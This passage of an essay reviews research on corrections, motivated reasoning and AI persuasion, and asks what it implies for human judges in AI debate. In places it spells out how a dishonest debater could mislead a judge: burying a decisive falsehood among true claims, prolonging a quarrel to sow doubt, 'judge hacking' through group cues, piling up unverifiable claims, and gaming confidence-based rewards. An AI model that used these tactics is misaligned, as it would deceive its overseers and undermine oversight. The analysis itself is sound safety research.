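Fact-checks' effect on knowledge is much better established than any effect on support for the speaker. Porter and Wood tested 22 fact-checks in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and the United Kingdom in September and October 2020, according to George Washington University's *Fact Checks Curtail Misinformation Beliefs*. Working with local fact-checking organisations, they randomly assigned who saw each correction. Their paper, *The global effectiveness of fact-checking* (2021), reports that false beliefs declined in all four countries and that most of the effects could still be detected more than two weeks later. *Correcting campaign misinformation*, which followed people during the 2017 British general election, reports only a short-term effect, but that would be enough for a judge who gives a verdict straight after a debate.

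*Fact-Checking* (2020), a meta-analysis of 30 results from 20,963 people, puts the average effect on political beliefs at 0.29 standard deviations. If beliefs follow a bell curve, the average person who sees a fact-check ends up more accurate than about 61% of people who don't. The effect is smaller when the fact-check refutes only part of a claim, uses a graphic scale of truthfulness, or addresses a claim from an election campaign. People's existing beliefs, ideology and knowledge also weaken it considerably.

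Pooled figures like this depend heavily on which experiments they include. *Debunking*, a meta-analysis that is not limited to politics, found an effect about four times as large, at 1.14 to 1.33 standard deviations. It also found that people still believed much of the misinformation after the correction, especially if they had come up with their own reasons to support it.

*Would I lie to you?* notes that people often rely more on a corrected falsehood when drawing an inference than when asked directly whether it is true. Similarly, the French voters learned the share of men among refugees but still moved towards Le Pen's view of why refugees come. So a judge could correctly reject a debater's claim when asked about it and still let it influence the final answer.

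### Approval or an answer

The studies led by Barrera, Swire, Nyhan and Aird each measured belief in the claim and support for the speaker. Porter and Wood's paper and the two meta-analyses report effects on beliefs, while Wintersieck's results are about how audiences judged the speaker. Which kind of evidence applies to AI debate depends on what the judge has to decide.

Suppose a debater makes a false claim, its opponent refutes it, and 70 out of 100 judges accept the refutation. If the judges rule on whether the claim is true, the liar wins 30% of the time. On the scoring used earlier, its average reward is −0.4, and training pushes it to stop making the claim. Suppose instead that the judges choose the debater they found better overall, and 55 of them prefer the liar because it was clearer and more likeable. The liar's average reward is then +0.1, even though 70 judges accept that its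 claim was false. If the lie did not affect their preference, as in the studies of Trump's supporters, training does not push the debater to stop making the claim.

When a judge gives an overall verdict, a debater can also easily hide a decisive falsehood among true statements. The Australians kept their opinion of a politician when half of what they read was true, so a debater with nine sound claims and one false one might lose very little approval, even if its whole answer depended on the false one. The original design for debate offers some protection, because the debate is supposed to narrow to a single point that the judge can check. The designer of a debate can also make the judge's question as specific as possible, or instruct judges to rule against any debater whose central claim turns out to be false. Some experiments use software to check quotations, so the judge does not have to.

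Politicians may still be more careful when they expect a fact-check, as they may be when they expect a debate. Aird and colleagues cite evidence that American state legislators made fewer inaccurate statements after researchers reminded them that fact-checkers could damage their reputations. An AI debater in training has no reputation to protect unless its designers build one into the reward. Without one, a correction can deter it from making inaccurate statements only by changing the verdict.

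All of this assumes the correction is right. Wintersieck's viewers responded to the banner the same way whether it came from Fox, MSNBC or the fact-checking site PolitiFact. In a second experiment, Swire and colleagues attributed their explanations to Democrats, Republicans or a neutral website, and the label made little difference to how much people's beliefs changed. Neither study tested false corrections, but people who take so little notice of the source might accept those too. The risk is greater in an AI debate, where the correction normally comes from an opponent who gains by making it.

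## What do onlookers learn when one speaker corrects another?

The judge of an AI debate watches one party correct another, as do people who read arguments between strangers on social media. Researchers have measured how seeing someone else corrected changes these onlookers' beliefs, an effect they call observational correction. This research is closer to AI debate than research on professional fact-checks is, because the correction comes from another participant in the conversation. But most of it tests only true corrections, while in an AI debate the dishonest debater also issues corrections.

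### Corrections from strangers

Emily Vraga and Leticia Bode did much of the early work. In a typical experiment, participants read an imitation news feed in which one person shares a false story and others reply that it is false. People who see the replies usually believe the story less. For this reason, *Observed correction* (Bode and Vraga, 2025), which draws on eleven experiments and seven surveys, recommends that ordinary users correct each other.

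A correction's effect on onlookers depends on who makes it. Vraga and Bode (2018), in *Using Expert Sources to Correct Health Misinformation in Social Media*, found that a single correction from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the American public health agency, reduced false beliefs, but a single correction from another user did not. An AI debater lacks the CDC's reputation, so the result for ordinary users is probably more relevant. Vraga and Bode advise users to make up for their lack of authority by having several people reply and by linking to a credible source.

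Later evidence is less encouraging. *The Small Effect of Short User Corrections on Misinformation* reports an experiment with 3,000 people in Brazil, India and the United Kingdom. Short corrections from users slightly reduced belief in misinformation in Brazil and India, often by too little to rule out chance. They had even less effect in the United Kingdom, where few participants believed the misinformation to begin with. Adding a link to a fact-check made little difference.

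Researchers also disagree about whether corrections of scientific misinformation work at all. Chan and Albarracín combined 245 results from 75 studies and found an average effect of 0.11 standard deviations, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Butler, DeGutis and colleagues reject that conclusion in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation* (2025). Chan and Albarracín defend their method in *Reply to corrections are effective for science misinformation* (2025), including their decision to pool two kinds of experiment: those that compare people who read a correction with people who saw only the misinformation, and those that compare them with people who never saw it.

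Pooling the two comparisons can hide a real effect. Suppose 10% of people believe a false claim without any prompting, 50% believe it after reading misinformation, and 30% believe it after also reading a correction. Belief after the correction is 20 points lower than after misinformation alone but 20 points higher than with no prompting, so the two comparisons average to zero. A judge in a debate will hear the false claim either way, so the comparison with misinformation alone is the relevant one for her.

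How long a correction lasts seems to depend on whether people remember it. In *Sustaining corrected beliefs in false news headlines over time*, participants who no longer recognised that a headline had been corrected believed the headline at least as much as they had at the start. As with fact-checks, this fading matters less for a judge who rules straight away.

### Answering a science denier

Schmid and Betsch (2019), in *Effective strategies for rebutting science denialism in public discussions*, tested a format much more like a debate. They ran six online experiments with 1,773 people in Germany and the United States. Five were about a vaccine against dysomeria, a made-up disease, and one was about climate change. Participants said how willing they were to get vaccinated, on a scale of roughly 0 to 100, then heard or read a discussion with a science denier and answered the question again.

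The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four versions of the discussion. In one, nobody answered the denier. In the others, an advocate for science responded in one of two ways or in both:

- **Topic rebuttal** supplies the facts. When the denier says that nobody should take a vaccine that is not 100% safe, the advocate describes the vaccine's safety record and how official laboratories screen every batch.
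- **Technique rebuttal** exposes the trick in the argument. The advocate points out that demanding 100% safety is an "impossible expectation", because no medical product can meet it, not even aspirin. Other common techniques include citing fake experts, selecting evidence and alleging a conspiracy.

The table gives the average change in willingness to get vaccinated in the five vaccine experiments.

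| | Germany, 112 students | Germany, 164 adults | Germany, 201 adults | US, 227 adults | US, 921 adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No answer to the denier | −19.9 | −17.0 | −15.5 | −12.1 | −13.4 |
| Topic rebuttal | −9.0 | −11.8 | −2.8 | −4.4 | −2.4 |
| Technique rebuttal | −7.6 | −7.0 | −10.6 | −5.7 | −2.6 |
| Both | −5.6 | −0.7 | −4.2 | −3.0 | −2.6 |

In every experiment, the denier did the most damage when left unanswered. Across the six experiments, having an advocate present protected people's intentions by 0.57 standard deviations. The separate effects of topic rebuttal (0.33) and technique rebuttal (0.31) are smaller partly because each comparison group includes people who saw the other kind. Using both was not reliably better than using one. Climate change was an exception, since the denier made people's attitudes to climate action slightly less favorable but did not change what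 they intended to do.

Rebuttal rarely undid all the damage. In the largest experiment it removed about four-fifths of it, but in one of the German experiments topic rebuttal removed less than a third. Every figure in the table is negative, so on average people were less willing to get vaccinated after the discussion, even when the advocate answered well. Schmid and Betsch conclude that an advocate should take part unless refusing would get the event cancelled. Some of the remaining drop may not be due to the denier, because people who start near the top of a scale have more room to move down than up, and no group answered the questions twice without hearing the denier.

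Willingness to vaccinate can also fall without the audience reaching the wrong verdict. Participants in the largest experiment started at about 82 on average, so even after a 13-point drop, they still clearly favored vaccination on average.

The short-term benefit of rebuttal seems fairly well established. The same researchers found it again in *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism*, and a Canadian team found it in the first round of an experiment on face masks, described below. In one experiment, Schmid and Betsch tried to measure the effect again after a week but abandoned the analysis because the people who dropped out differed between the experimental groups.

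They were less successful at explaining why rebuttal works. They found no evidence that technique rebuttal made the denier's arguments seem weaker, which is what one would expect a good rebuttal to do. It also did not work by making people more alert to attempts to persuade them. If the advocate did not persuade people by helping them see a flaw, an advocate who claimed to see a flaw in a sound argument might persuade them equally well.

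### When the correction is false

Schmid and Betsch tested the effect of giving a denier an opponent, which is only half of what happens in an AI debate. People who heard the denier unanswered were in the same position as a judge in consultancy whose adviser has the wrong answer, and adding an opponent helped. But debate also gives the truthful speaker an opponent, who may do as much harm as the denier's opponent did good.

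Suppose the truthful debater's correction lowers the judge's confidence in the false answer by 15 points, and the liar's correction lowers her confidence in the true answer by 10. The truth has a net gain of 5 points. If the two effects are equal, the truth gains nothing, however large they are. The value of corrections in debate therefore depends on the difference between the two effects, but most studies of correction measure only the effect of the truthful one.

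Vraga and Bode, in *Correcting What's True*, measured both. They chose two health stories that people in a pre-test found about equally implausible. The true story was that the bite of a "zombie tick" can make people allergic to red meat. The other, which was false on the evidence then available, was that fluoride in drinking water lowers intelligence. American students saw one of the stories in an imitation Facebook feed, followed by two replies. The replies called the story either completely true or completely false, and linked to articles on a fact-checking site and in a newspaper. The articles' headlines did not reveal the answer, so replies on either side could cite them as support.

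On a five-point scale, students rated the truth of the story at 2.62 on average when the replies confirmed it and 2.38 when the replies rejected it. The effect was almost identical for the true story and the false one. Only 41% of students could remember the content of the replies, but the effect was also similar for both stories among the 156 students who remembered everyone's position correctly, so inattention may not be the explanation.

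Two stories are too few to settle the question, because any difference between true and false corrections could be due to the topics, ticks and fluoride. *Social corrections act as a double-edged sword by reducing the perceived accuracy* (Stoeckel, Stöckli and colleagues, 2024) used 47 stories and 6,621 people in three countries. Each participant rated the accuracy of nine social media posts on a four-point scale. Some posts appeared alone, and others had comments calling them false. The researchers varied how many people made or liked these comments and whether a comment included a link. The table shows how far the comments lowered the ratings, from the least effective version to the most effective.

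| | False news, rightly corrected | True news, wrongly corrected |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 0.10 to 0.13 | 0.05 to 0.17 |
| Italy | 0.03 to 0.12 | 0.07 to 0.12 |
| Germany | 0.10 to 0.16 | 0.10 to 0.14 |

Stoeckel and colleagues found no significant difference between the effects of corrections on belief in true and false news. A bare comment such as "Well, this is a blatant lie" worked about as well as one with a link. In Germany, false corrections lowered belief in true news even when the post showed the source's logo. People who did well on a test of careful reasoning were no better at resisting false corrections, which is discouraging for anyone hoping to find good judges by selecting thoughtful people.

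In Italy and Germany, participants saw comments defending the post next to the comments attacking it, a simple form of two speakers contradicting each other. Readers still did not distinguish true corrections from false ones. *The Power of the Crowd*, a later book by Stöckel, Stöckli and colleagues based on the same experiments, attributes the effect to recency, meaning that readers give extra weight to whatever they read last and do little to evaluate it.

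These experiments show that corrections persuade people, but not that true corrections persuade them more than false ones, which AI debate depends on. But this was a hard test, because the participants had almost nothing to judge by. The comments were short, the links in the tick and fluoride experiment were ambiguous by design, and nobody exposed the false corrections, whereas in an AI debate the truthful debater would reply to them.

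### When the liar answers back

In *The Challenge of Debunking Health Misinformation in Dynamic Social Media Conversations*, Mourali and Drake (2022) tested whether a longer exchange helps. In October 2020, they showed 500 Americans part of a Reddit discussion. A user called "citizen-health" claimed that face masks cause a new disease, "mask mouth". A user called "Health_Scientist" replied that there was no scientific evidence for it. Citizen-health then rebuked the scientist and repeated the claim, and the scientist corrected it again. One group read only the original claim, and each of the other groups read one more message than the group before it.

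The table shows what people thought afterwards, measured on seven-point scales. The first column of results is calculated from the estimates in Mourali and Drake's statistical model.

| Last message read | Change in support for wearing masks | Strength of the false side's arguments | Belief that there is an objectively true answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claim | −0.51 | 2.75 | 5.91 |
| Correction | −0.03 | 1.95 | 6.18 |
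| Rebuke | −0.76 | 2.12 | 4.96 |
| Second correction | −0.65 | 2.34 | 5.31 |

The first correction undid almost all of the damage, but the rebuke erased that gain and the second correction did not restore it. Recency alone can't explain this, because the scientist spoke last in the final group.

The rebuke made people less sure that there was a true answer to whether people should wear masks, but it did not make them think better of the false argument. Mourali and Drake estimate that this doubt accounts for about a fifth of the rebuke's effect, leaving most of it unexplained. The rebuke was also the only message with a picture, which showed skin irritation and may have contributed to the effect.

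The implications for AI debate depend on what the judge is asked. A judge who must say which answer is true, but has come to doubt both, may guess, so a liar could raise its chances from poor to even just by prolonging the quarrel. But people in this experiment still rated the false side's arguments as weak after the rebuke, and their opinion of the scientist's arguments did not change significantly. A judge asked which side argued better might therefore have chosen the scientist. Doubt may also be less of a problem on narrower questions, such as whether masks cause a particular disease, than on questions that depend partly on values, such as whether people should wear masks.

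None of these experiments had two equally skilled speakers correct each other for several rounds and also varied which speaker was right. Mourali and Drake always had the scientist defend the true claim. Vraga and Bode varied which side was right, but nobody in their feed answered the replies.

In Vraga and Bode's experiment, the false replies could cite a fact-check as support because its headline left the verdict open. They advise fact-checkers to put the verdict in the headline, since most people never click on the link. The verified quotations used in some debate experiments would make it harder to misrepresent a source this way, but the judge would still have to work out whether a quotation supports the claim.

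## Do prior beliefs stop people from weighing arguments?

A judge may come to a debate about gun laws with her mind partly made up. Many psychologists think that people in this position engage in motivated reasoning, meaning that they weigh evidence to reach the conclusion they want rather than an accurate one. If judges do this, they may finish a debate with the same belief they started with. Critics accept much of the evidence for this view but interpret it differently. They think people respond to unwelcome evidence much as they respond to any other evidence, and still disagree afterwards because their beliefs were far apart at the start.

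### Two studies of the death penalty

The best-known experiment comes from Lord, Ross and Lepper, in *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization* (1979). They surveyed 151 Stanford students and chose 48 with firm views on capital punishment, half of them in favour and half against. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and the other that it does not. The students saw each study's result first, then its method, some criticisms and the replies to them. The researchers varied which method went with which result, so a preference for one method could not explain the students' ratings of the studies.

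Each group found the study that supported its view more convincing and said that reading both had strengthened its original view. Guess and Coppock (2020), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, repeated the procedure online with 118 people and found the same pattern. All figures below are on scales from −8 to 8.

| | Supporters, 1979 | Opponents, 1979 | Supporters, repeat | Opponents, repeat |
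|---|---|---|---|---|
| How convincing was the study finding deterrence? | 1.4 | −2.1 | 4.0 | −1.5 |
| How convincing was the study finding none? | −1.8 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.7 |
| Self-reported change in support for the death penalty | +1.5 | −1.7 | +2.6 | −3.1 |

In 1979, when the students had seen only a study's result, both groups said they had moved toward it. Opponents reported moving away from the deterrence study's result only after they had read the criticisms and replies. That could be a problem for AI debate, which consists mostly of criticisms and replies. But in the repeat, opponents reported a slight move away after seeing the result alone, so the criticisms may not be the cause.

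### How people treat unwelcome arguments

In *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, Taber and Lodge (2006) studied what people do while they read arguments. Across two experiments, 262 students rated four arguments for and four against either gun control or affirmative action. Taber and Lodge took the arguments from real political groups and told the students to set their feelings aside.

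Students still tended to rate arguments for their own side as stronger. They also spent a second or two longer on unwelcome arguments, and the difference was four to seven seconds among students who knew a lot about politics or felt strongly about the issue. In the second experiment, students wrote down their thoughts. Unwelcome arguments prompted far more thoughts than welcome ones, and almost all of them attacked the argument. In a separate task, students could choose whose arguments to read, and the most knowledgeable chose their own side 70% to 75% of the time. A debate prevents this kind of selection because the judge has to read both sides, but it doesn't stop her from reading one side more critically.

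The least knowledgeable students and those with weak opinions mostly showed little bias. The most knowledgeable third ended up with views on affirmative action 27% more extreme than before. An overseer could choose judges who don't much care about the question, but Taber and Lodge warn against admiring the unbiased students, who in their view lacked the motivation and knowledge to defend an opinion and were not especially fair-minded.

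### Are people who are good with numbers worse?

Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2013), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, tested whether skill protects people from this bias. They gave participants a problem that many people get wrong. Suppose a rash improves in 200 of the 300 patients who use a new cream, and in 80 of the 100 who don't. The improvement rate is lower with the cream (67%) than without it (80%), but a hasty reader sees that 200 is more than 80 and concludes that the cream works.

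More numerate participants did better than less numerate ones when the numbers described a treatment for a rash. When the same numbers described the effects of a gun ban, answers became less accurate and divided along political lines, most sharply among the most numerate. Kahan and colleagues concluded that these people used their skill selectively, to reach the answer that suited their politics.

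This second finding has not held up as well as the first. *Motivated Numeracy and Active Reasoning* (Connor, Sullivan and colleagues, 2019) reports a similar experiment on immigration with 746 people in Western Europe. Participants again misread data that conflicted with their politics, but more numerate participants were no more polarised than the rest. Ballarini and Sloman reported that they could not replicate the effect at all, in a study mainly about reducing bias. A 2017 guest post for Kahan's research group, the Cultural Cognition Project, questioned whether that study was a fair replication.

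Choosing numerate judges could make verdicts worse on politically charged questions if the original result is right, but not if Connor and colleagues are right. Participants in these experiments worked through the numbers alone. In a debate, an opponent would have every reason to point out that 67% is less than 80%, and the experiments did not test whether a biased judge could ignore that.

### Wanting a conclusion or expecting it

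Tappin, Pennycook and Rand raised a more basic objection in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning* (2020). Researchers can randomly assign which evidence a person sees, but not her politics, and people with different politics also believe different things. A conservative may rate a study showing that gun bans reduce crime as weak because she dislikes its conclusion, or because she finds the conclusion implausible given her other beliefs. Both explanations predict the same low rating.

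A calculation shows how much prior beliefs alone can affect people's judgment of a study. Suppose half of all studies are sound and always find the right answer, and the other half are so poor that their results are coin tosses. Anna thinks there is an 80% chance that the death penalty deters murder, and Ben thinks there is a 20% chance. Both read a study that finds deterrence.

Ben expects a sound study to find deterrence 20% of the time and a poor one to find it 50% of the time, so he should put the chance that this study is poor at 50/(20 + 50), or 71%. Anna expects a sound study to find deterrence 80% of the time, so she should put it at 50/(80 + 50), or 38%. They disagree sharply about the quality of the study even though neither cares what the answer is.

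But Ben should still move towards the study's conclusion. His belief in deterrence should rise from 20% to 43%, and Anna's from 80% to 92%. If they then read an equally good study that finds no deterrence, both should return to their starting beliefs. So differing beliefs can explain why each side prefers the study it agrees with, but in this example they can't explain why mixed evidence would drive the two sides further apart.

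Even if the two sides moved apart after seeing the same evidence, that would not prove they were reasoning toward the conclusions they wanted. Guess and Coppock point out that moving apart can be rational if the sides disagree about what evidence they would expect to see if a claim were true. Druckman and McGrath (2018) similarly suggest that Democrats and Republicans may disagree about which information on climate change is credible. Taber and Lodge concede that "skepticism" could replace "bias" throughout their article, since a carefully considered opinion may deserve more trust than a political opponent's new argument.

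### Opposed groups that move the same way

For AI debate, the practical question is whether people on opposite sides move apart. The 1979 experiment could not establish this because every student read the same mixed evidence, so there was no comparison group to show what effect the evidence had. The researchers also asked students how much their views had changed instead of measuring those views before and after. Taber and Lodge criticized this reliance on self-reports and measured views twice, but they too had no comparison group. In *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* (1996), Kuhn and Lao concluded that mixed evidence sometimes makes moderate views more extreme, but not often.

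Guess and Coppock supplied the missing comparison by randomly assigning 686 people to read different pairs of reports on the death penalty. Some read two reports finding that executions deterred crime, some read two finding that executions increased it, and others read a mixed or inconclusive pair. Their estimates imply that reading the two reports that found deterrence, rather than the two that found increased crime, raised belief in deterrence by about one point on a seven-point scale. The effect was nearly the same for supporters and opponents of the death penalty. Support for the penalty changed less, by about 0.7 points among supporters and 0.2 among opponents.

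In another of their experiments, 1,169 people watched pairs of videos about the minimum wage. The table gives the change in the hourly wage that people thought the law should require, compared with people who saw one video on each side.

| | Opponents of a higher minimum wage | Supporters |
|---|---|---|
| Two videos in favour | +$0.60 | +$1.40 |
| Two videos against | −$0.70 | −$1.70 |

A third experiment, on gun control, took place just after the June 2016 mass shooting in Orlando and hardly changed anyone's views. Across all three experiments, 23 of the 24 estimated effects were in the direction of the evidence, and 11 were statistically significant.

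Coppock (2022), in *Persuasion in Parallel*, extends the argument to 23 randomised experiments. He finds that people on opposing sides usually move in the same direction by similar amounts, so the gap between them stays about the same. An article or video typically changes opinion by about five percentage points, and a third to a half of that effect remains after ten days.

He makes an exception for information about which groups hold which opinions. Hearing that Republicans in Congress support a bill tends to raise support for it among Republican voters and lower it among Democratic ones. A debater could exploit this by hinting that people the judge dislikes favor the opposing answer. This would be a simple form of judge hacking, and the debate's designers would have to forbid it explicitly.

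Both sets of experiments can be right, because rating an argument is different from being moved by it. Coppock imagines an uncle arguing for tougher border security at dinner. His progressive relative ends the evening furious with him but slightly more willing to spend money on the border. A judge of an AI debate could react the same way. The lopsided ratings that Lord's and Taber's teams found matter most if she has to say who argued better, while the more encouraging evidence on changes in belief matters most if she has to say how likely each answer is.

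However, neither this evidence nor the research on corrections shows that true claims persuade people more than false ones. Guess and Coppock invented the reports on gun control and the death penalty, and people tended to shift their views toward whichever side a report supported.

Guess and Coppock also acknowledge that a heated argument may harden people's views in a way that reading a dry summary of research does not. The Reddit exchange about face masks, where a rebuke undid the effect of a correction, suggests this caution is justified.

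### The backfire effect

Correcting a false belief may even strengthen it, which researchers call the backfire effect. Nyhan and Reifler (2010) put corrections into imitation news articles and found that some had this effect. Conservatives who read that Iraq had not had weapons of mass destruction became more likely to believe that it had. If judges commonly reacted like this, an honest debater who pointed out a lie could make them more likely to believe it.

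Prior beliefs do not seem to stop people from weighing arguments. According to Guess and Coppock, Wood and Porter ran 36 versions of the original backfire experiment on different issues for *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2019), and a correction backfired in only one. Coppock adds that Wood and Porter's later book tested more than fifty corrections and found no backfire. Wood and Porter also worked with the original researchers on the 2016 experiments in which Trump's supporters accepted the FBI's crime statistics.

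There are exceptions. Nyhan and colleagues twice found that correcting a myth about vaccines made people who were already wary of them less willing to get vaccinated. But that was a change in what people intended to do, and a judge of a factual question would only have to say whether she believed the myth. Guess and Coppock also note that a few individuals could react badly without it showing in the average. On present evidence, a designer of AI debates should worry more about judges who move too little in the right direction than about judges who move in the wrong one.

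### Good reasoning and a wrong verdict

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence, shows how this can happen. It is simplest in terms of odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before × strength of the evidence

The strength of a piece of evidence is how many times more likely it would be to appear if the claim were true than if it were false. Suppose a judge gives the true answer a 20% chance before a debate, so her odds are 1:4. She then hears an exchange that would be three times as likely if that answer were true than if it were false. Multiplying her odds by 3 gives 3:4, which is a probability of 3/(3 + 4), or 43%.

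She has given the debate exactly the weight it deserves, and she is much closer to the truth. But she gives the true answer only a 43% chance, so she names the false answer as the winner. A motivated judge who ignored the debate and stayed at 20% would give the same verdict, so we can't tell from the verdict alone which kind of judge she was.

| Belief in the true answer before | After a debate favouring it 3 to 1 | Verdict | Strength needed for the truth to win |
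|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25% | Wrong | More than 9 to 1 |
| 20% | 43% | Wrong | More than 4 to 1 |
| 30% | 56% | Right | More than 2.3 to 1 |
| 50% | 75% | Right | More than 1 to 1 |

This is reasonable if her starting beliefs are well calibrated, meaning that her confidence matches how often she is right. Answers she considers 20% likely would then be true one time in five, so siding against them would usually be correct. The danger is in subjects where most people confidently believe something false, because the same mistake recurs across many questions.

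A reward that depends only on the verdict works badly on these subjects. With this judge, the truthful debater receives −1 whether it argues superbly and brings her to 43% or says nothing useful and leaves her at 20%. The liar receives +1 for defending what she already believed. With many judges, better arguments do raise the truthful debater's reward, because a debate that favors the truth 3 to 1 persuades everyone who starts above 25%. But if most judges start below 25%, a debater that can choose its side will learn to choose the popular falsehood.

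### Rewarding confidence instead

One alternative is to reward the debaters according to the judge's stated confidence. The table shows what the truthful debater earns when the judge starts with 20% confidence in the true answer, depending on how strongly the debate favours the truth. The second row puts the judge's final confidence on the same scale as the verdict, where certainty in the true answer earns +1 and certainty in the false one earns −1. The liar always receives the negative of the truthful debater's reward.

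| Reward based on | 1 to 1 | 3 to 1 | 9 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| Final confidence | −0.60 | −0.14 | +0.38 |
| Change in confidence, in percentage points | 0 | +23 | +49 |
| Number of times her odds double | 0 | 1.6 | 3.2 |

Rewarding final confidence gives the truthful debater a reason to improve its arguments even when it can't yet win. But at 3 to 1 the truthful debater still earns less than the liar, so a debater that can choose its side will choose the false answer.

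Rewarding the change in the judge's confidence fixes this, because whoever moved the judge comes out ahead. But measuring that change in percentage points makes the reward depend on where she started. A debate that triples her odds adds 23 points if she starts at 20%, but only 12 if she starts at 80%. Counting how many times her odds double avoids this, since tripling them counts as about 1.6 doublings wherever she starts.

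These schemes rely heavily on the number the judge reports. By the last measure, a judge who goes from 99% to 99.9% has doubled her odds more than three times, and the debater earns slightly more than it would for a 9-to-1 debate in the table. Few people can tell those two levels of confidence apart, so trained debaters might learn to seek small changes in the reported number that mean nothing. Paying judges for accurate answers might make them report their confidence more carefully. It would not help if rhetoric had convinced them, because the debater earns the same reward for a change in confidence whether evidence or a trick produced it.

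The judge's confidence is useful to the overseer even if it doesn't affect the reward. The judge in the example was close to undecided, but her verdict of "false" doesn't show that. An overseer who saw that she gave the true answer a 43% chance could ask for a second debate. If that debate produced new evidence of the same strength, rather than repeating the same arguments, the judge's odds would rise from 3:4 to 9:4. She would then give the true answer a 69% chance and change her verdict.

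## Do false claims persuade as well as true ones when one AI argues alone?

A judge who gives every argument its proper weight will still go wrong if the arguments she hears for false answers are as good as those for true ones. Researchers have measured how much an AI system can change people's views when nobody argues against it, which puts the listener in the position of a judge in consultancy. These experiments show how persuasive a false case can be when unopposed, and so how much an opponent would have to undo, but they don't test debate itself.

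### AI systems against champion debaters

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI systems with skilled and well-paid human persuaders. They ran four preregistered experiments, meaning they published their plans before collecting data. The experiments included 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated the proposal again. The researchers did not tell them whether the persuader was a person or an AI. A comparison group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

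To make the human side strong, the researchers held a tournament among 1,154 members of the public and selected roughly the top tenth. They also recruited 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours researching them, and could win a prize of £1,000. The table shows how many points each group of human persuaders moved people, relative to the comparison group, and how many more points the AI systems moved them.

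| Human persuaders | Number | Effect of the humans | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in the tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The coaching consisted of two four-hour sessions in which debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and looked at what it would have written at each point in their old conversations. They did slightly better afterwards, but the improvement could be due to chance. No individual persuader in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average. Among people who had opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group.

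In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to either an AI or a canvasser from a firm that used to raise funds for the charity. The canvassers raised the average donation by about 7 pence, and the AI by about 21 pence.

### More claims in less time

The AI systems wrote 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Conversations with the restricted AI had just as many turns, so the unrestricted AI's lead did not come from keeping people talking for more turns. But the restriction changed length and speed together, so we can't tell how much each contributed. The experiment's rules also slowed the debaters, who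 could not paste in prepared text or type while they waited for a reply.

The researchers think the number of factual claims explains the result. An unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the restricted one about 12. Across 13 groups of conversations, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how far people's views moved, while the average number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. After allowing for the number of claims, the team found no reliable difference between AI and human persuaders. The link between claims and persuasion is a correlation, and it has several possible explanations. Each claim may add a little, a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument a particular person finds convincing, or people may take a long list as a sign of a strong case.

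Participants were poor at noticing falsehoods. Whether they felt their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05, where 1 would be a perfect match). They felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones.

The AI's lead over humans matters little for AI debate, where both debaters may be copies of one model and write equally fast. The reason for the lead matters more, because if people respond to the number of claims and can't tell which are false, a debater with the false answer can make up the evidence it lacks. The 2018 proposal limits debaters to short statements, which would keep the number of claims down. But the same limit applies to the honest debater, and refuting a claim usually takes more words than making it.

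### What optimising for persuasion does to accuracy

In an earlier study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models, each arguing without an opponent, try to persuade 76,977 people in the UK on 707 political issues. They checked 466,769 of the models' claims and found that 81% were accurate, but several of the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

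One of these methods was a prompt that told the model to focus on facts and evidence. It was the most persuasive of the eight strategies tested, 27% more effective than just telling the model to be persuasive. It also led a March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o to make many more claims, but only 62% of them were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts. For GPT-4.5, accuracy fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another.

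Another method resembles debate training more closely. At each turn, the model drafted at least 12 replies, and a second model, trained on earlier conversations, picked the one it predicted would be most persuasive. With open-source models, this moved people 2.3 points further and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. The loss of accuracy was small, but this method only chose among replies the model would have written anyway, and training that rewarded persuasion directly could change the replies themselves.

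The researchers also estimated the effect of combining the most persuasive settings:

| | Average conversation | Most persuasive settings |
|---|---|---|
| Points by which people moved | 9.4 | 15.9 |
| Factual claims | 5.6 | 22.1 |
| Share of claims that were inaccurate | 16.0% | 29.7% |
| Inaccurate claims (calculated) | about 1 | between 6 and 7 |

Listeners in the most persuasive conversations also heard about three times as many accurate claims as listeners in the average conversation, so they may have learned more. But an opponent would have six or seven false claims to correct, compared with only one in the average conversation.

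More persuasive models are not always less accurate. When Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues gave models of different sizes the same conversational training, the larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate. The falsehoods may also be a by-product of making more claims rather than what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it became no more persuasive, though this was a weak test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Across all the conversations, they also found no sign that inaccurate claims were especially persuasive once they controlled for the total number of claims.

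On this evidence, false claims persuade about as well as true ones. Training an AI that argues alone to persuade would then give it no particular reason to lie or to check its facts.

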